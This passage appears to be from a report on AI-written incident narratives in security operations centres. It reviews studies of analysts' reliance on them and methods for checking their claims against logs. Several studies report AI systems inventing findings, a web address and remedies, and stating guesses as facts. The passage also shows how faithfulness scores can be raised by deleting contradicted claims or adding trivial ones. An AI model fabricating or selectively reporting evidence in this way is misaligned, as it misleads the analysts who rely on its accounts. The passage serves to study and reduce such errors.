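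An analyst's confidence is unwarranted when it exceeds what the records support. To detect this, a researcher needs the analyst's probability for a claim and a separate estimate of the probability that the records justify. If an analyst is 90 percent sure that someone stole data from laptop L14, and the records justify only 30 percent, the excess is 60 percentage points. The confidence is unwarranted even if the theft turns out to be real.

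A high rate of reuse does not show that analysts are catching faulty drafts. Suppose 90 of a system's 100 drafts are right. An analyst who checks everything will reuse those 90 and reject the other 10. An analyst who rejects ten at random will also reuse 90, but on average nine of those will be faulty. Only someone who knows which drafts are faulty can tell the two analysts apart.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) sums up earlier research on two kinds of mistake that people make with automated aids: errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. Errors of omission are probably harder for a SOC to discover, because nobody has a reason to reopen a ticket that an analyst has closed as harmless.

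### Google's analysts

Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, worked with 18 security analysts at Google, 12 of whom had at least ten years of experience. They chose 50 closed incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten each of cloud intrusion, coin mining, exposed credentials, malware and phishing. Each ticket already had a summary by a human analyst. The researchers gave the rest of each ticket to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, and asked it for a two- or three-sentence summary.

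The model had an easier task than an AI investigator does because the tickets included the analysts' own comments on what they had found and done. It only had to summarize a finished investigation, not interpret raw logs.

In the first experiment, 15 analysts read the tickets and chose the better of two summaries, labeled only A and B. They preferred the human-written summary in 128 of 211 comparisons and the AI-written one in 83. The gap was widest for malware, at 33 to 9, while preferences were nearly even for phishing and coin mining. The analysts also explained each choice, and the researchers sorted the explanations by topic.

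| Complaint | About the AI summary | About the human summary |
|---|---|---|
| Missing details | 73 (35%) | 87 (41%) |
| Factual errors | 89 (42%) | 9 (4%) |
| Too long or too short | 35 (17%) | 23 (11%) |
| Hard to read | 5 (2%) | 29 (14%) |

The AI summaries were easier to read than the human-written ones, and analysts complained slightly less often about missing details. Factual errors were the AI summaries' main weakness. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer models.

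Many of the errors would be hard to notice without the ticket:

- One summary gave the impression that security software had blocked some malware before it ran. In fact the first stage had run, and the software had stopped only the second.
- Another used an incident's internal codename as the name of the malware.
- A third reported that a support engineer had immediately told a user to change credentials. The ticket contained only an analyst's recommendation that the engineer do so.
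- Some summaries included remedies that nobody had recorded, such as a project owner who was "working to improve security measures".
- One gave a guess about how a key had leaked as if it were a finding.
- One left out that investigators had found no evidence of anyone using an exposed key, which is the result a stakeholder would most want to know.

The 42 percent is the share of comparisons in which an analyst complained of a factual error, not the share of summaries that contained one. About four analysts judged each incident, so a single bad summary could produce four complaints. The tickets were confidential, and the researchers who sorted the explanations had no access to them, so they could not check whether a complaint was right or whether an analyst had missed something. One analyst accused a human-written summary of "hallucinations", apparently believing that an AI system had written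 it.

Kramer and colleagues therefore show that experienced analysts notice many errors when they have the ticket open and someone has asked them to judge. They do not count the errors that analysts missed. Researchers can estimate that number from the overlap when several people check the same texts. Suppose one analyst finds six errors, another finds five, and three of these are the same. The second analyst found half of the first one's errors, so the five are probably about half of all the errors. That makes about ten in total, of which the two analysts found eight between them. The estimate assumes that they worked independently and that every error was equally easy to find. If both tend to miss subtle errors, the true number is higher.

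### Editing the drafts

In a second experiment, 15 analysts wrote summaries of new incidents, 67 from a blank page and 75 from an AI draft. They typically changed 27 percent of a draft's characters and left its length about the same. They reported correcting at least one factual error in 44 of the 75 drafts and none in 27, and gave no answer for the other four.

In about one draft in four, the analysts changed less than 1 percent of the text. Those drafts may have been accurate, or the analysts may have missed their errors, and the amount of editing doesn't show which. Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference was too small for the sample to establish that editing saves time. The analysts found editing easier than writing from scratch for 48 percent of the drafts and harder for 17 percent.

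One analyst valued writing because it made them step back from the details and check that the investigation had answered its original questions and that everything fitted together. An analyst who edits a draft that already fits together may skip that check.

Two more analysts then compared the 75 edited drafts with the original human summaries of the same incidents. In 150 comparisons, they preferred the AI-assisted version 116 times (77 percent), preferred the original 17 times, and judged the two equal 17 times. This is good evidence that an AI draft plus an expert editor can produce a summary that other experts like, but weaker evidence that the AI draft was the reason. The originals came from ordinary working days, perhaps under time pressure, while the analysts who edited the drafts knew they were in a study. The 67 summaries that analysts wrote from scratch in the same experiment would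 have made a fairer comparison.

The analysts who edited the drafts were less enthusiastic. Of the 13 who answered a survey, five thought that starting from a draft gave better summaries, five thought it gave worse ones and three saw no difference. Kramer and colleagues suggest that they may have worried about errors that turned out to be rare or minor. The judges may also have liked that the edited drafts were longer and more detailed, with a median of 345 characters compared with 264 for the originals.

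### A university's tickets

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) looked at everyday work, whereas the analysts at Google were taking part in an experiment. During 14 months in a university's SOC, two of the researchers worked regular shifts as junior analysts and built an AI agent called the Companion, which ran mostly on a 30-billion-parameter model. For each ticket, the Companion looks up outside addresses in reputation services, finds the internal machine in the logs and traces it to an owner. It then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It can read the SOC's data but cannot change any system.

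In the last four months, experienced analysts could use the Companion whenever they liked. The researchers compared 108 of its drafts with the reports the analysts filed. Six analysts took part, but three handled 100 of the tickets.

The analysts were more willing to adopt the Companion's account of the evidence than its judgment. They used at least some of the draft's text on 98 tickets (91 percent), but kept its verdict on 72 (67 percent) and its recommended action on 74 (69 percent). They largely rewrote some of the 98 drafts, but on 59 tickets the final report was at least 95 percent similar to the draft. On the 34 tickets where they deleted the recommended action, they usually left nearly everything else in place.

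The published counts also show which verdicts the analysts changed.

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Closed as benign | Left uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Of the 36 verdicts that analysts changed, 34 became less serious. Analysts never overturned any of the 38 "benign" verdicts. All 38 may have been right, since most alerts are harmless. But if 2 percent of such verdicts concealed a real attack, a group of 38 would include no attacks 46 percent of the time. The table is therefore very weak evidence of whether these analysts would notice an attack that the Companion had missed. The practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed said that as they delegated more to language models, their concern was shifting from false alarms to missed attacks of this kind.

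### Errors the analysts caught

On seven tickets, the Companion's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst's was "benign". Banstola and colleagues consider six of these disagreements to be matters of judgment. Most were about how much an outside address's clean reputation should offset a suspicious pattern in its traffic.

The seventh was a clear mistake. A Windows machine had contacted a harmless public service that shows users their own internet address. The alert fired because some password-stealing malware uses the same service, and its reference list included a page about one such program. The Companion reported that program as if it had been found on the machine, although the reference list was the only connection and the Companion's own draft included a search of the machine that had found no matching activity.

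On another ticket, the Companion named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any tool's output. The invented address followed the pattern described in the alert, so it looked like the real ones around it. The analyst discovered the problem by asking where the address had come from.

Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant and did not trust the Companion blindly. It shows that at least one analyst asked a good question at the right time. But the researchers could count only the inventions they recognized, and analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets. Analysts may have checked its work in other ways. They added their own screenshots on 51 tickets, and on 12 they supplied details that the Companion's tools had failed to find.

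The researchers acknowledge that the Companion's reasoning influenced the analysts, who therefore cannot independently judge its accuracy. They suggest having other analysts redo some of the tickets. Until someone does, nobody knows how many of the 72 shared verdicts were correct. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion, and may have picked ones it was likely to handle well.

### The effect of screenshots

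The Companion's first version reported its lookup results as text. The text was accurate, but analysts hardly used it, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then had the software capture a screenshot of each page it consulted. The language model could write false text, but it could not fabricate these screenshots because it could not produce images.

Analysts used the Companion for only three tickets in the four weeks before the screenshots were added, compared with 105 in the following two months. By the last four weeks they were using it for 48 percent of tickets. Median similarity between draft and final report rose from 50 to 97 percent, though three tickets are far too few for a baseline. Analysts also began writing their own instructions for the Companion, and in July the researchers revised its standard report layout, so the screenshots may not explain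 the whole rise. Still, the rise began soon after the screenshots were added, and analysts kept at least some of the images on 90 percent of the later tickets.

A screenshot is good evidence that a lookup took place and returned a certain result, but it does not show that the lookup was relevant. The Companion did look up the password-stealing program, so a screenshot of that page would have been genuine, but it would not have shown that the program was on the machine. Screenshots protect readers much better against invented records than against unsupported connections between real records and the incident.

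### Deleted uncertainty

On 26 tickets, the analyst deleted a statement in the Companion's draft that the alert was uncertain and closed the ticket as benign. There are two plausible explanations.

One explanation, which Banstola and colleagues favor, is that the analysts had information the Companion lacked. Fifteen of the 26 alerts were of a single kind, in which a device had contacted a domain with the default name of a Cloudflare tunnel. Such a tunnel makes a computer on a private network reachable from the internet. Attackers use tunnels to control machines they have broken into, but students also set them up for ordinary projects, and the university's network is full of students' own devices. The analysts knew from experience how common this ordinary use was, but the Companion had no data on it.

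The other is overconfidence. Analysts cannot tell from their experience with tunnels in general what one particular device was doing. If one campus tunnel in 500 is malicious, the chance that at least one of 15 is malicious is 3 percent. If the rate is one in 20, the chance is 54 percent. The analysts never wrote the rate down, so a reviewer cannot check it. An analyst with a queue to clear also has a reason to prefer a clean verdict.

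Each explanation may be true of some tickets. Either way, the analyst ended up more certain than the AI-written text, so these deletions are poor evidence that a confident narrative persuaded anyone. The draft may still have added to that certainty, because a page of clean lookup results can be reassuring even when the verdict below it is "uncertain".

The researchers also counted deleted uncertainty only when the analyst closed the ticket as benign, so the count does not show how often analysts removed a hedge from an accusation. To find out which explanation is right, the researchers could contact the device owners or ask analysts to give a probability and a reason before filing. A sentence such as "Student tunnels are common here, and we did not contact the owner" would keep both the local knowledge and the remaining doubt in the report.

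### Queries, forum posts and a focus group

Analysts who use a general chatbot seldom ask it for a judgment. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. About 31 percent asked about commands, often in the form "what does this do", and 22 percent asked for help with writing. About 4 percent asked for a judgment, such as whether something was malicious.

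The researchers conclude that analysts prefer evidence and make their own decisions. That may be right, but an explanation can include a judgment the analyst didn't ask for. GPT-4 often inferred the intent behind a command and pointed out suspicious behavior. The study did not measure whether GPT-4's answers were correct or what the analysts decided afterwards. Unlike a chatbot's answer, an AI-written incident narrative can also arrive before the analyst has asked anything.

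Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analyzed 892 posts from security forums on Reddit. Practitioners praised language models' capabilities and the time they saved, but most comments on reliability were negative. One poster complained that a model would "hallucinate evidence to prove" its conclusion. Another said that correcting a model took nearly four times as much effort as handling incidents. Posts about uses people had adopted discussed scripting and report writing more often than triage and incident response.

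These posts are good evidence that many practitioners distrust AI output in principle. But practitioners cannot complain about errors they did not notice, so the posts are poor evidence of how many they miss. The researchers also could not verify who the posters were.

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared the security decisions of a focus group that worked unaided with those of a group that had help from a language model. They report that the model made routine decisions more accurate and consistent, but that it could also reduce the variety of people's thinking. Less variety would matter to a SOC that relies on a second analyst to catch the first one's mistakes. The researchers call the study exploratory. Members of a focus group influence one another, so two groups are closer to two observations than to a full sample, and the difference might have come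 from the people in each group.

### Where the summary appears

Larger experiments have tested how AI summaries affect the general public. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people an AI summary and a set of customer reviews for each of four products. The researchers wrote positive and negative versions of each summary, so some summaries contradicted the reviews. Participants rated the product on a five-point scale before and after they read each one.

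On average, the summary moved participants' attitudes toward its view by about 0.9 points when they read it before the reviews and by 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence in either order. When the two conflicted, people moved further toward the reviews. They often did not realize how much the summary had affected them. In about 28 percent of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful although the summary had moved them more. They made the opposite mistake in about 5 percent of cases.

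Encouragingly for a SOC, the reviews could still change participants' minds after they had read the summary. But Wang and colleagues showed the reviews to every participant, and there were only four short ones per product. An analyst has to decide to open the records, and a convincing narrative gives them less reason to do so. The experiment also asked for opinions about products, which have no correct answer, so it cannot show whether anyone's confidence was unwarranted.

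In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect of position. They showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health topics, with an AI summary at the top of the page, in the middle or not at all. The summaries shifted attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. A summary at the top shifted attitudes somewhat more than one in the middle did, but position had no detectable effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Position could therefore affect persuasion more than reliance.

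Some of the summaries also had more influence on people who knew little about the topic or who trusted AI more, though not on every outcome. An experienced analyst may therefore be harder to sway than a new one.

### Explanations, citations and warnings

According to the studies that *Trusting the Tool* reviews, explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. This fits what happened at the university, where the analysts started using the Companion once they could glance at a screenshot instead of repeating a lookup.

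A citation in an incident narrative may work the same way. An analyst can check a claim in seconds if the citation opens the exact log line. Few people will look through a file of 10,000 lines, but a citation to one may still make the claim seem better supported. When a system attaches a citation to every claim, sound or not, a citation is not evidence for the claim until somebody reads the cited source.

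The wording of a hedge probably matters too. Nath and colleagues cite earlier research in which a general notice that the model may make mistakes had little effect on how much experts believed it. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on house prices in which showing the model's confidence in each estimate helped people trust it to the right degree. An analyst can act on a specific hedge such as "the gateway does not log clicks", but not on a disclaimer at the foot of the page. However, the deleted uncertainty at the university shows that even a hedge about a particular alert may be missing from the final report.

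Warnings can also backfire. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of people who use AI agents, found that warnings led some people to trust the agent more, perhaps because a system that warns about risks seems well designed. Only 24 percent confirmed noticing a security notice at the start of the task. Technical expertise gave little protection, since IT professionals tended to treat good performance as a sign of security. People who habitually questioned the agent's behavior did better.

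*Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely less on AI when they must decide for themselves before seeing its recommendation. A SOC could ask analysts to look at the main records and enter a provisional verdict before the narrative appears. This would add time to every ticket, and Singh and colleagues note that such methods can make people ignore good advice. The extra step may be worthwhile for incidents in which a wrong decision would do serious damage.

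### An experiment to measure unwarranted confidence

To find out whether narratives mislead analysts, researchers would have to control the faults in each account and ask analysts how sure they are. The following design would do both.

1. **Cases.** The researchers prepare 16 incidents from simulated logs, so that they know what really happened. Half are attacks and half are harmless.
2. **Accounts.** They write each account as a narrative and as a table with one claim per row. The two versions contain the same claims, and readers of either can open the same records. An account with an invented click has it in both versions.
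3. **Defects.** Each incident has an accurate account and a defective one. The planted defects include a search that nobody ran, a hidden conflict between two clocks, an unsupported link and a deleted hedge. Some make a harmless event look like an attack, and others make an attack look harmless.
4. **Readers.** Sixty working analysts from several SOCs each judge all 16 incidents. Each analyst sees four accurate narratives, four defective narratives, four accurate tables and four defective tables. Across the whole group, every incident appears equally often in each of these forms.
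5. **Questions.** For each incident, the analyst chooses a verdict and an action, then gives a probability for a specific claim, such as "an intruder sent the data from L14". Only after finishing all 16 does the analyst go back and mark any claims that the records do not support. Asking for defects earlier would make everyone more suspicious than usual.
6. **Panel.** A separate group of experienced analysts sees only the records. They work alone, with plenty of time, and give probabilities for the same claims. Their average is the estimate of what the records justify.

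Suppose the panel puts the probability of an intruder at 40 percent, and the readers give these averages (the figures are invented):

| | Accurate account | Defective account |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 42% | 55% |
| Narrative | 45% | 70% |

Readers of the defective narrative would be 30 points too confident and readers of the defective table 15 points, so about half of the excess would come from the false claim and half from the narrative form. With accurate accounts, the narrative would add only 3 points. A SOC with these results would have good reason to replace its narratives with tables, or at least to show the table first. If both defective versions scored 70 percent, changing the format would not help, and the SOC would do better to remove the false claims.

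When a defect makes an attack look harmless, the researchers would measure how far the readers' probability falls below the panel's. They would also need the accurate accounts to recognize a reader who distrusts everything, because such a reader would find every planted defect but also reject many sound claims.

Sixty analysts should be enough. If an analyst's answers to similar cases have a standard deviation of 25 points, the experiment would measure the average difference between defective narratives and defective tables to within about 4.5 points, so a 15-point difference like the one in the example would be easy to detect.

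The panel could be wrong because its members may share professional habits, such as a readiness to see attacks. The researchers can test for this because they know what happened in each incident. If the panel gives each of ten claims a probability of about 40 percent, roughly four should be true. The researchers should also report how much the panel's members disagree, since an excess of 5 points means little if the members differ by 30.

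A more serious problem is that half of the accounts would be defective, probably a higher share than analysts see at work. People who find several errors in an hour start to look for more. A SOC could then place a few defective accounts in its real queue over several months, with the managers' approval and a way to stop any harmful action before it takes effect. That test would be slower and produce less data, but it would show what analysts do on a busy night when they expect nothing unusual.

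The same design could test remedies such as specific hedges, links to the exact log line, or a rule that analysts read the records first. It should also record how long each analyst takes, because those who read the narrative might reach the right verdict sooner when it is accurate. A SOC would have to weigh that benefit against the errors they miss when the narrative is inaccurate.

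## Checking each claim against its source

An analyst who distrusts a fluent narrative can split it into separate claims and check each one against the records. Researchers have automated most of this work, but an analyst can follow the same steps with a spreadsheet.

### The procedure

Many current methods build on FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023. It breaks a long text into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves, and reports the share that a trusted source supports. Later systems added steps before and after the judgment, and a full check now has five:

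1. Split the narrative into atomic claims.
2. Restore missing context, so that each claim makes sense alone. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Albert Einstein that splits at the word "and". The second half begins with "He", and the software replaces that with Einstein's name.
3. Find the records that bear on each claim.
4. Judge each claim supported, unsupported or contradicted. The prompt in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tells the judging model to use only the supplied evidence and to watch numbers, units and qualifiers such as "approximately".
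5. Revise the text or investigate further. *RH-RAG* (2026) describes a system that accepts a section if the sources support at least 80 percent of its claims. Otherwise it turns the failed claims into new searches and rewrites the section, for up to three rounds.

The first two steps can remove the claims that most need checking. "An attacker signed in and ran PowerShell" contains three claims: that an attacker signed in, that an attacker ran PowerShell, and that one person did both. Splitting the sentence at "and" loses the third. Similarly, if the splitter replaces "her laptop" with "L14" to supply context, the false claim that L14 belongs to Ortiz disappears before anyone has judged it.

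Splitting text into claims can also lose hedges. *TimeSage-EV* (2026), a data analysis benchmark, instructs its splitter to skip them. Given "the attacker may have used L14", a model could either drop the sentence or judge it without the "may".

Splitting claims into parts also makes checking less accurate. *AtomCite* (2026) tested a page-citation checker that passed a claim only if every part of it passed. The checker recognized 52 to 62 percent of supported multi-part claims. When it judged each claim whole, it recognized 89 to 92 percent and caught only slightly fewer errors. Small mistakes add up when every part must pass, so a checker that wrongly rejects one supported part in ten will pass a fully supported five-part claim only 59 percent of the time.

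How a claim is split also affects accuracy. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) found that splitting claims by a fixed scheme of who, what, when, where, why and how lowered accuracy by up to 27.6 percentage points compared with judging the claim directly, while free splitting lowered it by at most 7.4. A SOC still has good reason to split claims, because an analyst needs to know which part of a sentence failed the check.

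### The Ortiz narrative as nine claims

The Ortiz narrative contains nine claims in two sentences: "Ortiz clicked a phishing link. An attacker signed in with her stolen password, ran PowerShell on her laptop and then exfiltrated 2.1 GB."

| Claim | Evidence in the five records | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A suspicious message reached Ortiz's mailbox | Email gateway, 08:40 | Supported |
| Ortiz clicked its link | None, since the gateway does not log clicks | Unsupported |
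| Someone stole her password | None | Unsupported |
| Someone signed in to her account | Identity provider, 09:02 | Supported |
| PowerShell ran on L14 | Endpoint tool, 09:05 | Supported |
| L14 is Ortiz's laptop | The asset inventory assigns it to another employee | Contradicted |
| L14 sent 2.1 GB | Firewall, 08:55 | Supported |
| The transfer followed the sign-in | The firewall's time is seven minutes earlier | Contradicted |
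| The same person was behind all of it | None | Unsupported |

The records support four of the nine claims. All four describe single events, and the records support none of the claims that explain or connect the events.

An editor can raise the share to 4/7, or 0.57, by deleting the two contradicted claims, but the narrative then leaves out the order of events and the owner of L14, which are the strongest reasons to doubt the attack story. Correcting the two claims instead raises the share to 6/9, or 0.67, and gives the reader the right owner and the right order.

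The score also depends on how finely someone splits the text into claims. "Phishing", "attacker" and "exfiltrated" imply that the message, the sign-in and the transfer were malicious. Counting those as three more unsupported claims lowers the share to 4/12, or 0.33. Splitting the transfer into "L14 sent data" and "the amount was 2.1 GB" raises the original share to 5/10. A SOC should compare scores only when the same splitter produced the claims, and even then the list of failed claims is more useful than the score.

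An unsupported claim may still be true. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports an audit of about 20,000 claims from encyclopedia articles that a language model wrote from memory. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims that the auditors could confirm from their sources fell from 94 to 56 percent. The share found false stayed below 2 percent, and nearly all of the drop came from claims that could not be verified. Ortiz may really have clicked the link, and calling her might settle the question.

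### The accuracy of automatic checkers

Researchers often report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims the checker passes and the share of unsupported claims it catches. A checker that guesses at random scores 50 percent.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected summaries on which popular checkers disagreed and had people, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, label the errors. The best checker scored 58 percent on these deliberately hard cases. Before discussing their labels, the specialists sometimes agreed with each other no better than chance.

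A judge model's own knowledge can also mislead it. In *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify summaries as faithful, containing a true addition, or containing a false addition. GPT-4o's F1 score was between 0.46 and 0.50, versus 0.32 for guessing. The most troublesome were true additions, such as a note that Belfast is in the United Kingdom when the article did not mention it. A model that has learned how often phishing leads to stolen passwords might accept the claim about Ortiz's password for the same reason.

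Results from 2026 are better but uneven. In February, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reported an average balanced accuracy of 71 percent for a trained claim splitter paired with a small checking model. In November, *GauntletScore* (2026) described a system in which several independent readers check each part of a claim. The system matched the best published checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a public leaderboard that combines nine collections of claims and documents.

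High scores on that leaderboard may not carry over to incident narratives. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on the leaderboard's examples. Most of the explanations only located a matching passage, and few combined information from several sentences. The researchers discarded the fifth of examples that the model got wrong. Those may have been harder, so the figures could understate how much reasoning the leaderboard requires.

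They also show how matching fails. A strong checker rejected the claim that water boils at 100°C because the document gave the temperature as 212°F. A narrative in local time and a log in UTC would create the same difficulty. A checker can also make the opposite error and accept a claim because it shares words with the source. This was the most common error on general text for a small checker that Rao and Callison-Burch trained. A checker could make the same error on the Ortiz narrative, which shares many words with its records.

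*ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) is probably the test whose data is closest to a SOC's. It asks models to check claims against 80 real databases, where the evidence may come from millions of records. No model can read that much, so it has to write queries. More than half of the 30 models scored below 55 percent accuracy, and both commercial and open models struggled to report that evidence was missing. An incident checker often needs to report this, because it is the right verdict on the claims about the click, the stolen password and the single attacker.

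Finding the right record can matter more than judging it. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 63 real-world claims with 87 percent accuracy when it received the correct evidence. Its accuracy fell to 38 percent with evidence from a simple keyword search, which was worse than the 81 percent it scored with no evidence. The gap was much smaller on a second set of claims, which were about climate. A model can often judge public claims from memory, but it needs the record to judge a claim about who owns L14.

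Checks on structured data can be far more reliable. *Evidence-Bound Reasoning* (2026) describes software that compares claims about brain-tumor predictions with a structured list of the evidence behind each prediction. Across 6,620 test claims, the software found every planted error and flagged nothing else. Someone first has to turn each sentence into structured fields, and a language model used for this step can make mistakes. Still, ordinary code can compare two timestamps or look up an owner, so a SOC has no reason to leave those checks to a language model.

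A checker can also look accurate by certifying very few claims. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which traces numbers in AI-written papers to their source files, therefore reports recall and coverage as well as precision. Suppose a narrative has 20 claims, 15 of which have a genuine source, and the checker certifies only 5 claims, all from those 15. Its precision is 100 percent, but its recall, the share of sourced claims it certifies, is 5/15, or 33 percent. Its coverage, the share of all claims it certifies, is 5/20, or 25 percent, which leaves the analyst 15 claims to check.

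### DeepFaith and the detector's errors

Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, built such a check into a system that writes incident reports. A detector monitors computers and network traffic, estimates which stage an attack has reached and chooses a defense. An explanation module picks out the connections and timestamps that mattered most. A language model turns these outputs into a report, and a final module splits the report into claims and calculates its faithfulness:

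F = claims that match the evidence ÷ all claims

If F is below 0.8, the system writes the report again. In the paper's worked example, a report passes with a score of 0.83. Five matching claims out of six would give that score, and the analyst would also receive the claim that didn't match.

A second formula measures consistency in time:

C = events whose timestamp is among the key timestamps ÷ all events

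This formula ignores order. A version of the Ortiz narrative that gave the sign-in at 09:02, the command at 09:05 and then the transfer at 08:55 would score a perfect 1, because all three times are in the records. Phan and colleagues add a separate rule that events must appear in chronological order, which would catch the error. The original narrative contains no times, so someone would have to restore them before either test could work.

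DeepFaith's average faithfulness was 0.92, compared with 0.68 for the same language model without the structured evidence and grounding instructions. Consistency in time rose from 0.60 to 0.88. All the main tests used LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, so a newer model might have a higher baseline.

Part of the improvement is built into the method, because the system rewrites reports that score badly on F, and F is also the measure of its success. A fixed template that copied fields straight from the evidence scored only 0.72, although a copy should match its source almost perfectly, so the matching rule may have rejected some sound claims. An independent group of analysts could check this by judging a sample of the reports.

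The more basic limit is that DeepFaith treats the detector's conclusions as evidence, along with the raw logs. In the worked example, the detector gives a 78 percent probability that an attacker is moving from one machine to another. If the activity is actually an administrator doing routine maintenance, a report of an attacker still matches the evidence and passes. The tumor software likewise verified claims equally well whether the underlying prediction was right or wrong. A faithfulness score therefore can't replace checking the detector itself.

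Naming the source of a claim can limit the damage if the claim is wrong. "The detector put the probability of lateral movement at 78 percent" is true even if the detector is wrong, and the analyst knows to question the detector.

### GSAR and the price of a contradiction

A simple share treats every failed claim alike and gives no guidance on what to do next. Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, tries to improve on both points for AI systems that investigate operational incidents. A judge model sorts claims into four classes:

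- Grounded claims have support in the evidence.
- Ungrounded claims have none.
- Contradicted claims conflict with the evidence.
- Complementary claims offer another explanation that does not conflict with the rest. "Ortiz may be traveling" could be one.

Each claim also has a weight for its type of evidence. By default, a direct match with a tool's output counts 1.00, a finding that something is absent counts 0.70, and an inference by the model counts 0.60. If G, U, X and K are the total weights of the grounded, ungrounded, contradicted and complementary claims, the score is

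S = (G + K) ÷ (G + U + ρX + K)

The penalty ρ sets how much a contradicted claim counts against the report, and Kamelhar uses 0.5. A report with a score of at least 0.80 goes out unchanged. Between 0.65 and 0.80, the system rewrites the text from the same evidence, which takes little compute. Below 0.65, it plans a new investigation. After two unsuccessful new investigations, it releases the report marked as degraded.

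With every weight set to 1, the Ortiz narrative scores 4 ÷ (4 + 3 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.50, so the system would correctly investigate again. If an editor first deletes the two contradicted claims, the score rises to 4/7, or 0.57, as before. Kamelhar proves that such deletions always raise the score when there is any support, and keeps contradictions in the formula to prevent this, but the formula can't count claims that have already been removed from the report.

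The penalty has another odd effect: evidence that a claim is false can raise the report's score. Suppose the gateway did log clicks, and its log showed that Ortiz never clicked. The click would change from ungrounded to contradicted, and the score would rise from 0.50 to 4 ÷ (4 + 2 + 0.5 × 3) = 0.53. Kamelhar allows ρ to be no higher than 1, so a contradicted claim can never lower the score more than an ungrounded one of the same weight. A SOC that adopted the formula could set ρ above 1, since a claim that conflicts with the records deserves more alarm than one without a source.

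Although GSAR is meant for incidents, Kamelhar tested it on FEVER, a public collection of short claims about Wikipedia content. In the main tests, the judges placed only 6 to 37 percent of the false claims in the contradicted class. RAGAS, an older method, caught 63 percent on a sample of 200. Part of the difference arises because GSAR's judges also put some false claims in the ungrounded class, which the 6 to 37 percent does not include.

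For incident reports, it matters more that the scores agreed with a separate grader, Claude Opus 4.7, only on single claims. The agreement there was moderate, but it disappeared when Kamelhar had a model write summaries that deliberately included unsupported conclusions. The correlation was then about −0.25, although with 50 summaries the true value could easily be zero. The grader rated nearly all the summaries as poor, which makes any correlation hard to detect. Even so, the score did not work as a measure of quality on the texts that most resembled a faulty narrative.

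The checker can fail without warning. During the study, four runs lost access to their judge model and fell back on a simple set of rules. Their results looked normal until Kamelhar inspected the output. A SOC should log which model judged each claim as carefully as it logs the claims.

### From record to claim

Both scores start from the narrative, so they cannot measure what it leaves out. Finding those omissions requires a second check of whether each important fact in the records appears in the narrative. The Ortiz records contain at least eight such facts.

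| Fact in the records | In the narrative? |
|---|---|
| A suspicious message reached Ortiz | Yes |
| The gateway does not log clicks | No |
| Someone signed in to Ortiz's account | Yes |
| The sign-in came from a new country | No |
| An encoded PowerShell command ran on L14 | Yes |
| L14 sent 2.1 GB | Yes |
| The transfer came before the sign-in | No |
| L14 belongs to another employee | No |

The narrative covers four of the eight, or 0.50. Deleting its contradicted claims leaves this figure at 0.50, while correcting them raises it to 0.75. The next table compares several versions, with all of GSAR's weights again set to 1.

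| Version | Supported share | GSAR score | Facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Contradicted claims deleted | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Contradicted claims corrected | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Twelve true but trivial claims added | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Only "Someone signed in to Ortiz's account" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

Adding twelve trivial details, such as L14's serial number and operating system, would raise the original narrative's score to GSAR's threshold for release without correcting any of its errors. A narrative with only one safe sentence would get a perfect score but be nearly useless. Measuring coverage reveals both problems.

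*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) makes the same argument using data with a complete list of the facts. It scores models by F1, which here combines the share of claims that were supported with the share of facts that were covered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.81 in English and Grok 4.3 scored 0.86, while small models trained for the task scored about 0.98. Some models covered far fewer facts in other languages. Grok's coverage, for example, fell from 0.84 in English to 0.46 in Portuguese.

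Phan and colleagues also measured how much of the evidence each report reflected. Their fixed template seldom invented an event, but its rate of missing key evidence was high, at 22.5 percent. Checking only the claims in its reports would have made the template look good, because that check doesn't detect missing evidence.

No SOC has a complete list of facts, so someone has to choose the ones that would change the verdict or the next action. That person should choose from all the retrieved records before reading the narrative, because a good story makes the facts it leaves out seem unimportant.

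### What a citation can establish

A narrative with a citation after every claim looks ready to check, but a citation can be good in four different ways. Take the claim that someone stole Ortiz's password:

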